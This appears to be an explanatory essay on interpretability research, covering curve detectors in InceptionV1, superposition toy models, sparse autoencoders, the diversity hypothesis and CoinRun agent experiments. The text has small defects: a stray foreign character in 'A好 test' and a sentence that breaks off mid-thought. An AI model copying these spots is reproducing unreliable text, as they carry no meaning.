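# How far the parts of neural networks trained on diverse, realistic data can be understood

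## What it means to understand one part of a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. A training procedure sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern those calculations, by running the network on one example after another and adjusting them slightly each time to improve the output. People design this procedure, but nobody writes the weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about how the finished network does its job by reading through a few billion of them. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its starting point as a situation in which developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

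Studying a network piece by piece works only if the pieces make sense individually, and researchers disagree about how many of them do. Some suspect that pieces become understandable if the network is trained on varied, realistic data, but not otherwise.

### A unit that detects curves

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a category. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It consists of layers of units, or neurons, and each layer works on the numbers that earlier layers output. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. In symbols, the output is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the unit's weights and b the constant. This output is the unit's activation, and the unit "fires" when it is above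 zero. InceptionV1 applies each unit at every position in the image, so each unit (called a "channel" in networks of this design) produces a map of activations.

Unit 3b:379, in an early layer, belongs to a family that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes as curve detectors. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

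The photographs on which a unit fires most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it detects. For 3b:379, many of them are clocks, as Cammarata and colleagues report in *Curve Detectors*, and a researcher who looked no further might call it a clock detector. The team also tested the unit on artificial curves, and some of these simple drawings pushed its activation 24 standard deviations above average. When they rotated photographs, the unit stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels largely matched them.

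The weights are consistent with the same interpretation. Olah and colleagues found that the units in 3b:379's family take their input mainly from cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers, with strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve and negative weights for curves that bend the opposite way. Units in later layers combine the curve detectors into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The team also set the weights of replacement units by hand, based on its understanding of the mechanism, and these units behaved much like the originals.

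This is about as good as the evidence for any single unit gets, but it is still incomplete. The unit fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases contain no obvious curve. When *Curve Detectors* weights each case by how much it adds to the unit's average output, clear and imperfect curves account for 55%. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise. A closer look at such images often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed, which gives this explanation some support, but 45% is a large share to explain that way.

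### Two questions about a part

Here, local analysis means finding out what makes a part of a network respond and what its output does for the task. The curve detector responds to a curve at a particular orientation, and later layers use its output to detect circles, spirals and solid shapes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the description of a part in the same way and prefer to have both halves. A unit could respond reliably to curves even if later layers made no use of its output, and knowing that a classifier gets worse without some unit doesn't tell anyone what the unit detects.

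Researchers can easily be wrong about what makes a part respond. Sharkey and colleagues point to work in which the inputs that produced the strongest responses suggested a plausible meaning even for arbitrarily chosen combinations of units. In another case, human annotators gave very different meanings to the same part of BERT, a language model, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. For this reason, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, require a description to hold up on diverse inputs, including unusual ones that researchers make up as a test, and to match the downstream effects of changing the part's value.

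In language models, a part can also be an attention head. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer uses these lists to compute what it adds to them. Some additions come from blocks of units much like those in InceptionV1, and the others come from attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head gives the available tokens weights that sum to one, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the token's list. Local analysis of a head means finding out which tokens it draws information from and what later layers do with the result.

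Local analysis covers one part of a model across all inputs, but "local" also has an older meaning in the field, where it describes explanations of the whole model's behaviour near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time in this older sense. LIME hides random selections of the words in a text, or of the patches in an image, and records what the model predicts for each altered version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. In one demonstration, LIME was applied to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. It showed that the program relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always in those about atheism. The program was not a neural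 network, but LIME could still explain its predictions because the method uses only inputs and outputs.

Understanding one part also falls far short of a complete account of a network. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the role of many smaller weights around the curve detectors. More generally, Barez and colleagues warn that a researcher can find a real mechanism behind a network's behaviour and miss others that produce the same behaviour in parallel.

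### Units that respond to unrelated things

Another unit in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property common to all three by using a computer to generate images that excite the unit. These images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe a polysemantic unit, in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

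Polysemantic units are a serious obstacle to local analysis because their descriptions are long and the weights between them are hard to interpret. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's activations to the variables in a computer program. One can't understand the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight between two units without knowing what both units represent. If each unit has five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

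A popular explanation for why training produces such units is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. Instead of having its own unit, a feature can correspond to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and the patterns for different features can overlap. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a case of this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell which one is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, and found that it depended on each feature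 being rare.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and a polysemantic unit does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Their network has one unit that can only be on or off, and it faces four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the unit fires in just one situation, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the unit fires in two situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the unit that fires in two situations, even though the network has no overlapping patterns.

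If units are the wrong parts, researchers need some way to find better ones. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant list, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the f's indicate how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate copy and penalises it for large f's, which pushes most of them to zero. Any one input then comes out as a sum of a few dictionary entries, and with luck a person can put a name to each entry. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 units in a one-layer language model and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. They judged the typical entry to be interpretable, and clearer than the units.

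The copy is never perfect, and the part of the activity it misses, the reconstruction error, can matter a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, and its performance dropped to that of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's own training data. In another study they cite, autoencoders trained on general text had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts did. An experiment on the diversity of training data therefore has to separate the effects of the network's training data from those of the autoencoder's.

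The same network can look mostly opaque to someone who examines its units and mostly clear to someone who examines an autoencoder's dictionary, so a claim about how many parts people can understand needs to specify which kind of part it means.

### The diversity hypothesis and its neighbours

The best-known statement linking training data to understandable parts is the diversity hypothesis, which researchers proposed in 2020 after studying a network that had learned to play a video game with randomly generated levels. It holds that a network tends to develop features people can understand at some level of abstraction, such as edges or whole objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. The researchers considered it far from proven.

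The hypothesis considers diversity separately at each level, rather than as a single quantity that a data set has more or less of. Suppose a collection of dog photographs includes every breed, but all were taken in one studio against one grey backdrop. The data is diverse at the level of breeds but not at the level of scenery, so the hypothesis predicts readable features for muzzles and ears, and few or none for settings.

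The "if and only if" in the hypothesis implies two predictions. Without diverse training data, interpretable features should be rare, because a network that can memorise its examples doesn't need general features. With diverse data, interpretable features should usually appear. This second prediction was proposed more tentatively, since a feature must also be useful for the task. Because the hypothesis only describes what "tends" to happen, a single counterexample wouldn't refute either prediction.

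People often confuse the hypothesis with two other claims, that some parts of networks are understandable and that most are. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim that some parts of a network can be understood is the easiest to support, because one thoroughly tested example is enough. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the best examples fail, for instance because curve detectors respond to something that merely accompanies curves, or have an important second function that everyone missed. Such tests are possible. Olah and colleagues stress that someone who understands a group of connected units should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

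Examples of understood parts don't establish that most parts are understandable, because researchers choose which examples to show. Olah and colleagues do make this broader claim. After thousands of hours of looking at individual units, they believe that the typical unit, "or in some cases, other directions", is understandable. That qualification makes the claim harder to test, since a defender can always replace an unclear unit with a clearer direction. A fair test would fix the list of parts beforehand, draw from it at random, and check whether written explanations predict activations on new inputs. Frequent failure would count against the claim, as would a large reconstruction error, which would mean that the listed parts leave out much of what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues report that clean units seem rare in large language models, so the claim looks doubtful for units in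 those models.

The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses proposals to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. These proposals would work only if nearly everything in the network were a readable feature. For many other purposes, such as correcting one known fault, some readable parts would be enough.

The diversity hypothesis adds a claim about causes, which neither of the others implies. Most parts of a network might be readable because of its architecture or size, whatever data it was trained on. Finding readable parts in a network trained on diverse data therefore doesn't test the hypothesis unless there is a comparable network trained on narrow data. A好 test would train the same architecture on datasets that differ in diversity and as little else as possible. If the networks trained on narrow data were just as readable,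 that would be evidence against the "only if" half of the hypothesis. The "if" half would be in doubt if diverse data repeatedly failed to produce readable features that the task required.

### Diverse, large and representative data

It is hard to isolate diversity from other properties of a data set, because diverse data is usually large as well, and people use "representative" for several different things. Suppose an engineer wants a network to read handwritten postcodes from a whole country's mail. Ten million envelopes addressed by one clerk would be a large data set but not a diverse one, and would represent only that clerk's handwriting. Four hundred envelopes from four hundred writers, picked so that each style of handwriting appears exactly once, would be a small but diverse data set. It would not be representative, since the rarest style would count for as much as the most common.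 If the network instead had to read serial numbers that all come from one printer, three hundred labels drawn at random from the printer's output would represent its task very well, even though they are few and similar.

The envelopes with one writer per style are an example of what *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) calls coverage, or "Noah's Ark", which means having at least one example from every relevant group, in any proportions. The paper contrasts this with a miniature, a sample with the same proportions as the population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "representative" in that proportional sense and concludes that nobody can show a sample to be representative of a population whose distribution they don't know. Other authors call data representative when it merely suffices for learning patterns that generalise, and *Representativeness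 in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) documents this ambiguity. In the fullest sense, which is the one that fits the phrase "diverse, realistic data", a representative data distribution covers the variety of cases that the network will have to handle, in realistic proportions. The diversity hypothesis doesn't require realistic proportions.

The size and diversity of a dataset can in principle be varied separately. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied them one at a time on artificial data and measured how accurately a procedure picked out the relevant features of the input. Accuracy rose from 20% to 100% when a measure of diversity was raised from 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70% to 100% when the number of samples was raised from 200 to 2,000. Diversity produced a much larger gain, but partly because accuracy that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points.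 The experiment also measured whether an algorithm found the right features, not whether a person could understand a part of the trained network.

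## Theory: why diverse data might make parts understandable, and why it might not

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) explain why the diversity hypothesis might be true. They expect people to understand a feature only if it is fairly general, and they suspect that a lack of variety in the data usually limits generalisation. If so, more variety should usually lead to understandable features.

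The argument is that a network of limited size can't store a separate answer for every case in a sufficiently varied data set, so it does better by learning patterns that many cases share. Patterns that hold across very different cases tend to be ones people have concepts for, such as edges, wheels or plural nouns. A person who examines the network's parts should therefore recognise much of what those parts respond to.

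Suppose a network has to name the colour and shape of a figure, and every training picture shows a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. A single part that fires for red circles gives both answers, and nobody can tell whether it detects redness or roundness, because the two always occur together in this data. If the pictures include all nine combinations, the network can either store nine answers or learn six features, three for colour and three for shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, it can either store a hundred answers or learn twenty features, so the difference grows as the data becomes more varied.

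### Weak points in the argument

Diverse data prevents memorising only if it contains more cases than the network can store. Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with just a few pieces left and saved the results in tables. These tables are as diverse as possible because they cover every case, and a program that follows them plays perfectly, but they contain nothing that resembles a chess concept. Whether data is diverse enough must therefore depend on the size of the network as well as on the data.

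A network that can't memorise may also find a shortcut, a crude pattern that happens to work throughout the training data. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happened in their video game, which a player can solve by picking out small configurations of pixels. Making the images more varied doesn't remove a shortcut that still works on them. They conclude that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, since nobody has a measure of diversity in that sense.

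The biggest gap is between general features and human concepts. The best support I can find for this link in the literature comes from

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect generalisation to explanation through compression. The world contains regularities that carry over into training data, and a network generalises to the extent that it captures them. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long table of measurements of a pendulum. A network that generalises should likewise contain structure that has a short description. But a short description isn't necessarily readable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

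A feature could be general without being readable. Suppose some statistic of fine texture separates fur from feathers in every kind of photograph. Training on more varied photographs would favour this feature, because it keeps working where cruder ones fail, but a person looking at the images that most strongly activate the unit might see nothing they could name. Supporters of the argument can reply that human concepts also developed through varied experience of the same world, which is a reason to expect considerable overlap between those concepts and the network's features. They can also appeal to universality, the idea that different networks arrive at similar features, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses. But different networks could share features that people don't recognise, and only tests with human subjects can show how large the overlap is.

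### Two cases for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the missing assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable kind. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle allows for concepts that people don't have yet, as long as they could acquire them with enough time, good explanations and tools. It would fail if networks relied heavily on what the paper calls alien concepts, which no explanation could convey to a human.

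The paper doesn't argue that the principle is true or specify which intelligences it covers, so the principle is closer to a research proposal than to evidence. Even if someone proved it, the diversity hypothesis wouldn't follow. A person might, after years of work, understand a mechanism as a whole even if none of its parts meant anything individually, but local analysis requires each part to make sense on its own.

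Neuroscience offers another reason for optimism. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans a decade later. They used electrodes much larger than a brain cell, on living brains that nobody could pause, copy or run again. Evolution had done nothing to make those brains easy to study. If researchers could learn this much under such conditions, capable systems that people can partly understand are probably not rare, and engineers who aim to build them should be able to make them easier to understand than brains are.

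This is a good reason not to give up early, but it is weak evidence about individual parts. Stimulating a region shows how its activity affects behaviour, but not what makes the cells there respond. A rough match between a region and the human idea of reward also falls far short of explaining how the brain works out what is rewarding.

The comparison with brains also points to causes other than data. One is dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step. If it switches off 10% of them, a concept stored in one unit is lost in one of every ten steps, while a concept stored in three units is lost completely in only one of every thousand. Dropout therefore favors spreading each concept over several units, however diverse the data is.

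### Why rare features share space

Optimists also expect larger networks trained on wider data to have fewer polysemantic units, because they have enough units to give each concept its own. The theory of superposition casts doubt on this. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used takes a list x of n feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list of m numbers, and tries to recover the original:

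h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden number. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. Both features have importance 1.

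The network can keep the first feature and drop the second by setting W = [1, 0]. It then recovers the first feature exactly, but can only output a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's average value, p/2. The expected squared error is therefore that feature's variance, which is p/3 − p²/4 because the average square of a uniform value is 1/3.

Alternatively, the network can store both features with opposite signs, by setting W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU turns the negative value at the other output into zero. When both are active, the larger value comes out too small by the smaller value, and the smaller value comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6, so the two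 squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

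The threshold compares two fixed settings, and a trained network could reduce the error from sharing further by adjusting the constants. If the second feature's importance, I, is less than 1, sharing is better than dropping it when I > 2p/(4 − 5p). At p = 0.1, a feature with 6% of the first one's importance is still worth storing.

When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks, they found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, storing it in shared space and giving it its own dimension, much as the theory predicts. They also tried storing five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

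Diverse data tends to make individual features rarer. Suppose 60% of the pictures in a collection of dog photographs show floppy ears. Mixing these photographs into a general collection in which one picture in fifty shows a dog reduces that share to 1.2%. In the toy model, if floppy ears are paired with an equally common feature, dropping one feature causes slightly less error than sharing at 60%, but sharing causes about eighty times less error at 1.2%. The general collection also brings in thousands of other rare features that compete for the same space. Diverse data could therefore make the stored features more general and the individual units more mixed. The network would then be harder to read from its units, but it might be easier to read for someone who managed to recover the underlying directions.

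A larger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the toy model, as long as there are far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, so they remain just as crowded. Sharing should stop only when the network has room for every feature worth storing, and nobody knows how many that is for photographs or text.

How often a feature appears in the data matters, as well as whether it appears at all. Elhage and colleagues studied a network that arranged five equally common features in a pentagon, and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it when it became more common, and the network stopped storing it when it became rare enough. The same network could therefore store different features depending on whether its data set had one example of every kind or had realistic proportions.

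Shared space also makes weights misleading. In the two-feature example, WᵀW contains a weight of −1 from the first feature to the second output. The two features are independent and the weight is just a by-product of sharing space, but someone reading the weights might conclude that the first feature is evidence against the second. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such weights as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to explanations of a network in general.

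All this assumes that a network is trained to store independent features and reproduce them, which is far from what a classifier or a language model does. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The trade-off between the value of an extra feature and the interference it causes seems likely to apply in some form, but the figure of 4/7 and the pentagons may not.

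### Storing examples or storing features

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks unlimited fresh examples, so there was nothing to memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model on limited data, so we can directly examine the first half of the generalisation argument. Their data had 10,000 possible features, each present in about one example in a thousand, and the network had to compress them into two dimensions.

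When the network was trained on few examples, its features looked like a meaningless scatter when plotted. The training examples, however, sat evenly spaced around a circle, because the network had stored the examples themselves. With about 5,000 examples or more, it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, the result was messy, and the error on new examples rose before it fell as the number of training examples grew.

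Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, looked for what sets the switching point. The penalty on large weights had no effect on it, but how often features occurred did. The networks began to store features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the data. This fits the idea that a feature has to appear repeatedly, in different combinations, before training can separate it from the features that occur with it. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn's replication switched at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and nobody found out why.

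Within the toy model, this is good evidence that too little data leads to memorising and more data leads to general features. Whether diversity causes the change is less clear, because each additional example was a new random combination of features, so size and variety increased together. If the figure of ten sightings held more widely, more variety without more data could even encourage memorising. For example, a network trained on the four hundred envelopes with one writer per style would tend to store the envelopes rather than learn the styles.

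A network can also memorise some examples while learning general features from the rest. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples and repeated one of them five times. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example where a fifth would have gone. Large collections of text contain many repeated passages, so some parts of a language model might hold particular passages while others hold general features.

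Training on plenty of data led the networks to learn general features, but they still packed five features into two dimensions, so neither hidden unit represented just one. This experiment can't show whether general features match human concepts, because its features are arbitrary entries in a list.

### The strong feature hypothesis

There is considerable evidence that networks represent many features as directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, and holds that networks represent everything this way and that each direction has a meaning a person can grasp in isolation. If this is true, and researchers could undo the sharing perfectly and recover every direction, the list of directions would describe the whole network in terms people can understand.

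Critics doubt that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary can always split it further. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, the autoencoder may list nine coloured shapes instead of the six features the network uses. In the extreme, it could have one entry for every example, so a longer list of readable entries isn't evidence of a better explanation.

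Some parts may also have a clear function without corresponding to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats an operation needs a counter to track the repetitions. The counter is easy to understand if you know the program, but a list of inputs that produce the value 3 would look like nonsense. A network could contain variables like this, and researchers would class them as uninterpretable if they judged each direction by its strongest examples, as they usually do.

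The most serious objection is that a network's behavior might reflect knowledge that none of its parts represents. A chess program may choose one move over another because it scored better in a search through thousands of continuations. No part of the program represents why the move is good, and the only explanation is the whole search. A network's knowledge of how a knight moves could likewise be spread over many small heuristics, with no feature that represents the knight's move.

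Defenders of the hypothesis can answer part of this objection. Local analysis covers what a part does as well as what excites it, and studying what it does could reveal a counter. A language model also computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which leaves little room for a long search within a single step, though the model could still contain shorter procedures. Few researchers would defend the strongest form of the hypothesis.

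The diversity hypothesis may fail because a procedure can generalise as well as a feature, or better. For example, a search that works in every chess position is more general than any judgement about knights or pawns. Training on more varied positions might therefore push a network towards search and away from features that a person could read one at a time. The generalisation argument leaves out this possibility because it depends on the assumption that whatever generalises is a feature.

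### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small, readable mechanism, researchers still have to find it. They call such a mechanism a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the work of finding circuits grows with network size. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, which are made of layers of ordinary units and are also part of every standard transformer.

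One problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is to find, for a given network, input and number u, at most u units that produce the network's output for that input by themselves, with all other units removed. Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since 100 units form about 10³⁰ sets. They show that the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and for many such problems even finding an approximate answer is hard in the same sense.

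Less demanding questions can be easy to answer. One is to find a set of units that reproduces the output and contains at least one unit it can't do without, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. If the output is right with all the units and wrong with none, we can list the units in any order and use binary search to find a k where the first k units reproduce the output but the first k − 1 don't. For a million units, this takes about twenty tests. The resulting set may still contain many useless units.

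Explaining a model's predictions can be harder when the explanation only has to hold for realistic inputs, because someone has to specify which inputs are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows this for explanations of single predictions, such as a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0" whatever the other pixels show. For a decision tree, a simple model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, a computer can quickly find such a set with no unnecessary pixels. If the guarantee only has to cover images that really look like a 0 or a 1, the computer also needs a way to recognise those images. That may take a far more complicated model than the tree, and the task becomes NP-hard.

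Hardness results like these concern the worst case. The proofs typically translate a known hard problem into a question about a network, and training may never produce networks like the ones that result. Engineers regularly solve large NP-hard scheduling problems because the cases they meet have helpful structure. In effect, the diversity hypothesis is that some training data gives networks helpful structure too. The theorems don't exclude this, because they make no assumptions about where the weights came from. Unless P = NP, however, they do rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, so a method's success on some networks doesn't prove that it will work on others.

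Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as the right place to start when so little is known about the networks people want to explain. They also think experiments suggest that real networks are at least as hard to explain as the theory indicates, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't behave like the full model. But crude methods would produce these failures even if the underlying problem were easy.

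Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide some hopeful evidence. They joined a vision network to a copy containing only the proposed circuit, and used a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, to check that the two outputs stay close. The proof covers every input in a continuous region around chosen images, not just a sample. Their algorithms found circuits with such guarantees in standard test networks, while tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling. The result shows that some useful cases are easier than the worst case, but these networks are small compared with current language models, and it doesn't show how far the finding extends to larger networks.

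A proof that a circuit works doesn't show that it is the only explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components whose outputs the network combines by XOR, which makes equal values cancel out. The network outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ directly, so it is a complete circuit. Two others compute x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which combine to give x₂. Removing either one breaks the pair, so the pair looks just as minimal in a removal test, but it suggests a different account of how the network gets its answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looks for such ambiguity in small networks trained on logic gates, and notes that the number of possible interpretations of a single circuit grows exponentially with its size.

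## Experiments on game-playing agents trained on few or many levels

The most direct test of the diversity hypothesis is still Hilton and colleagues' experiment on their video game. They trained the same network on between 100 and 100,000 levels and rated how many of its features made sense to a person. The share rose with the number of levels, from about a fifth to more than four fifths, though the ratings are few and noisy.

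### The game and the network

The experiments use CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed to measure how well agents perform on levels they didn't train on. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and control how many the agent trains on. This helps separate the diversity of the training data from its quantity, because an agent produces its own data by playing, and it can play 100 levels for as long as it could play 100,000.

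Hilton and colleagues used a small network with five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same units at every position in the image, as in InceptionV1) and three ordinary ones. Its input was one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and it had no memory, so the game showed the character's speed in the top left corner of each image. They trained the network for about two billion steps of play with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens choices that lead to reward.

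The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action, and a value function, which estimates future reward. Each step of delay reduces the estimated reward by 0.1%. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced according to how many steps that will take. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.9. The fully trained agent failed about one level in 200.

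### Finding features through the value function

To find out what the network detects, the team combined two techniques. The first is attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the activations that produced it. Let a be the list of activations in one layer, and F(a) the value that the later layers compute from it. The attribution to activation i is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

Each attribution is an activation multiplied by the value's average sensitivity to it as the whole layer is scaled up from zero to its actual level. The attributions add up exactly to F(a) − F(0), the total change in the value. The average is used because sensitivity can change along the way. Suppose the value rises one-for-one with a coin detector's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, a small change in it doesn't affect the value, so a method that used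 only the sensitivity at that point would give the detector an attribution of zero. The average sensitivity along the path is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is how much the detector raised the value.

The second technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, reduces thousands of attributions to a few patterns. The team put attributions from a few thousand game images into a table A, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. They split positive and negative attributions into separate rows because the method requires non-negative numbers. The factorisation approximates A as a product WH of two smaller tables. Each row of H is a direction in activation space, and W contains the strength of each direction at each position. Most directions were close to a single channel, so these "features" are nearly the same as units.

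The researchers named each direction by looking at the patches of game images where it was strongest. With four directions, they found one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for enemies moving right or the player's own character. A larger set of sixteen, computed from activations rather than attributions, included directions for walls, steps and the ends of platforms. Several of its labels contain an "or", such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The direction labelled "coin" also responds to the white squares in the top left corner that indicate full speed to the right. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so one direction can represent both without ambiguity.

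The directions also helped explain odd behaviour. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin detector.

All these findings come from the third of the five convolutional layers. The team had much more trouble finding interpretable features elsewhere in the network, which they explained with the diversity hypothesis. The third layer locates objects, and CoinRun randomises their layout. The game has only a handful of low-level visual patterns, and the early layers seem to have memorised the colour combinations that identify them. Its high-level rules are also few and simple, and the later layers respond to mixtures of objects that nobody could interpret.

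The match between the readable layer and the randomised level is suggestive, but it is one observation about one network, and the team noticed it before forming the hypothesis. Architecture clearly mattered too. The design they started from had twelve convolutional layers, which spread the object detectors over several layers and mixed them with less readable features. Cutting the number to five, with the same training data, brought the detectors together in one layer.

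### From 100 levels to 100,000

For the main experiment, Hilton and colleagues trained two networks at each of seven settings. Two researchers rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. The table averages results over both networks, and interpretability ratings over both raters as well.

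| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% and 96.25% |

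Every network, including those trained on few levels, completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. In a network trained on 100 levels, the team found that the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level and the features picked out irrelevant background objects, so the network had apparently memorised how many steps were left.

Each average combines four ratings, since two raters each rated two networks. Each rating covers eight features, but the percentages are multiples of 1.25 rather than 12.5, so the raters must have used something finer than one yes or no per feature, perhaps ten judgements each. Even so, each row of the table covers only sixteen features from two networks. The raters also sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Without the 52.5% rating, the average for 100 levels would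 be about 9%, so the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels is probably noise.

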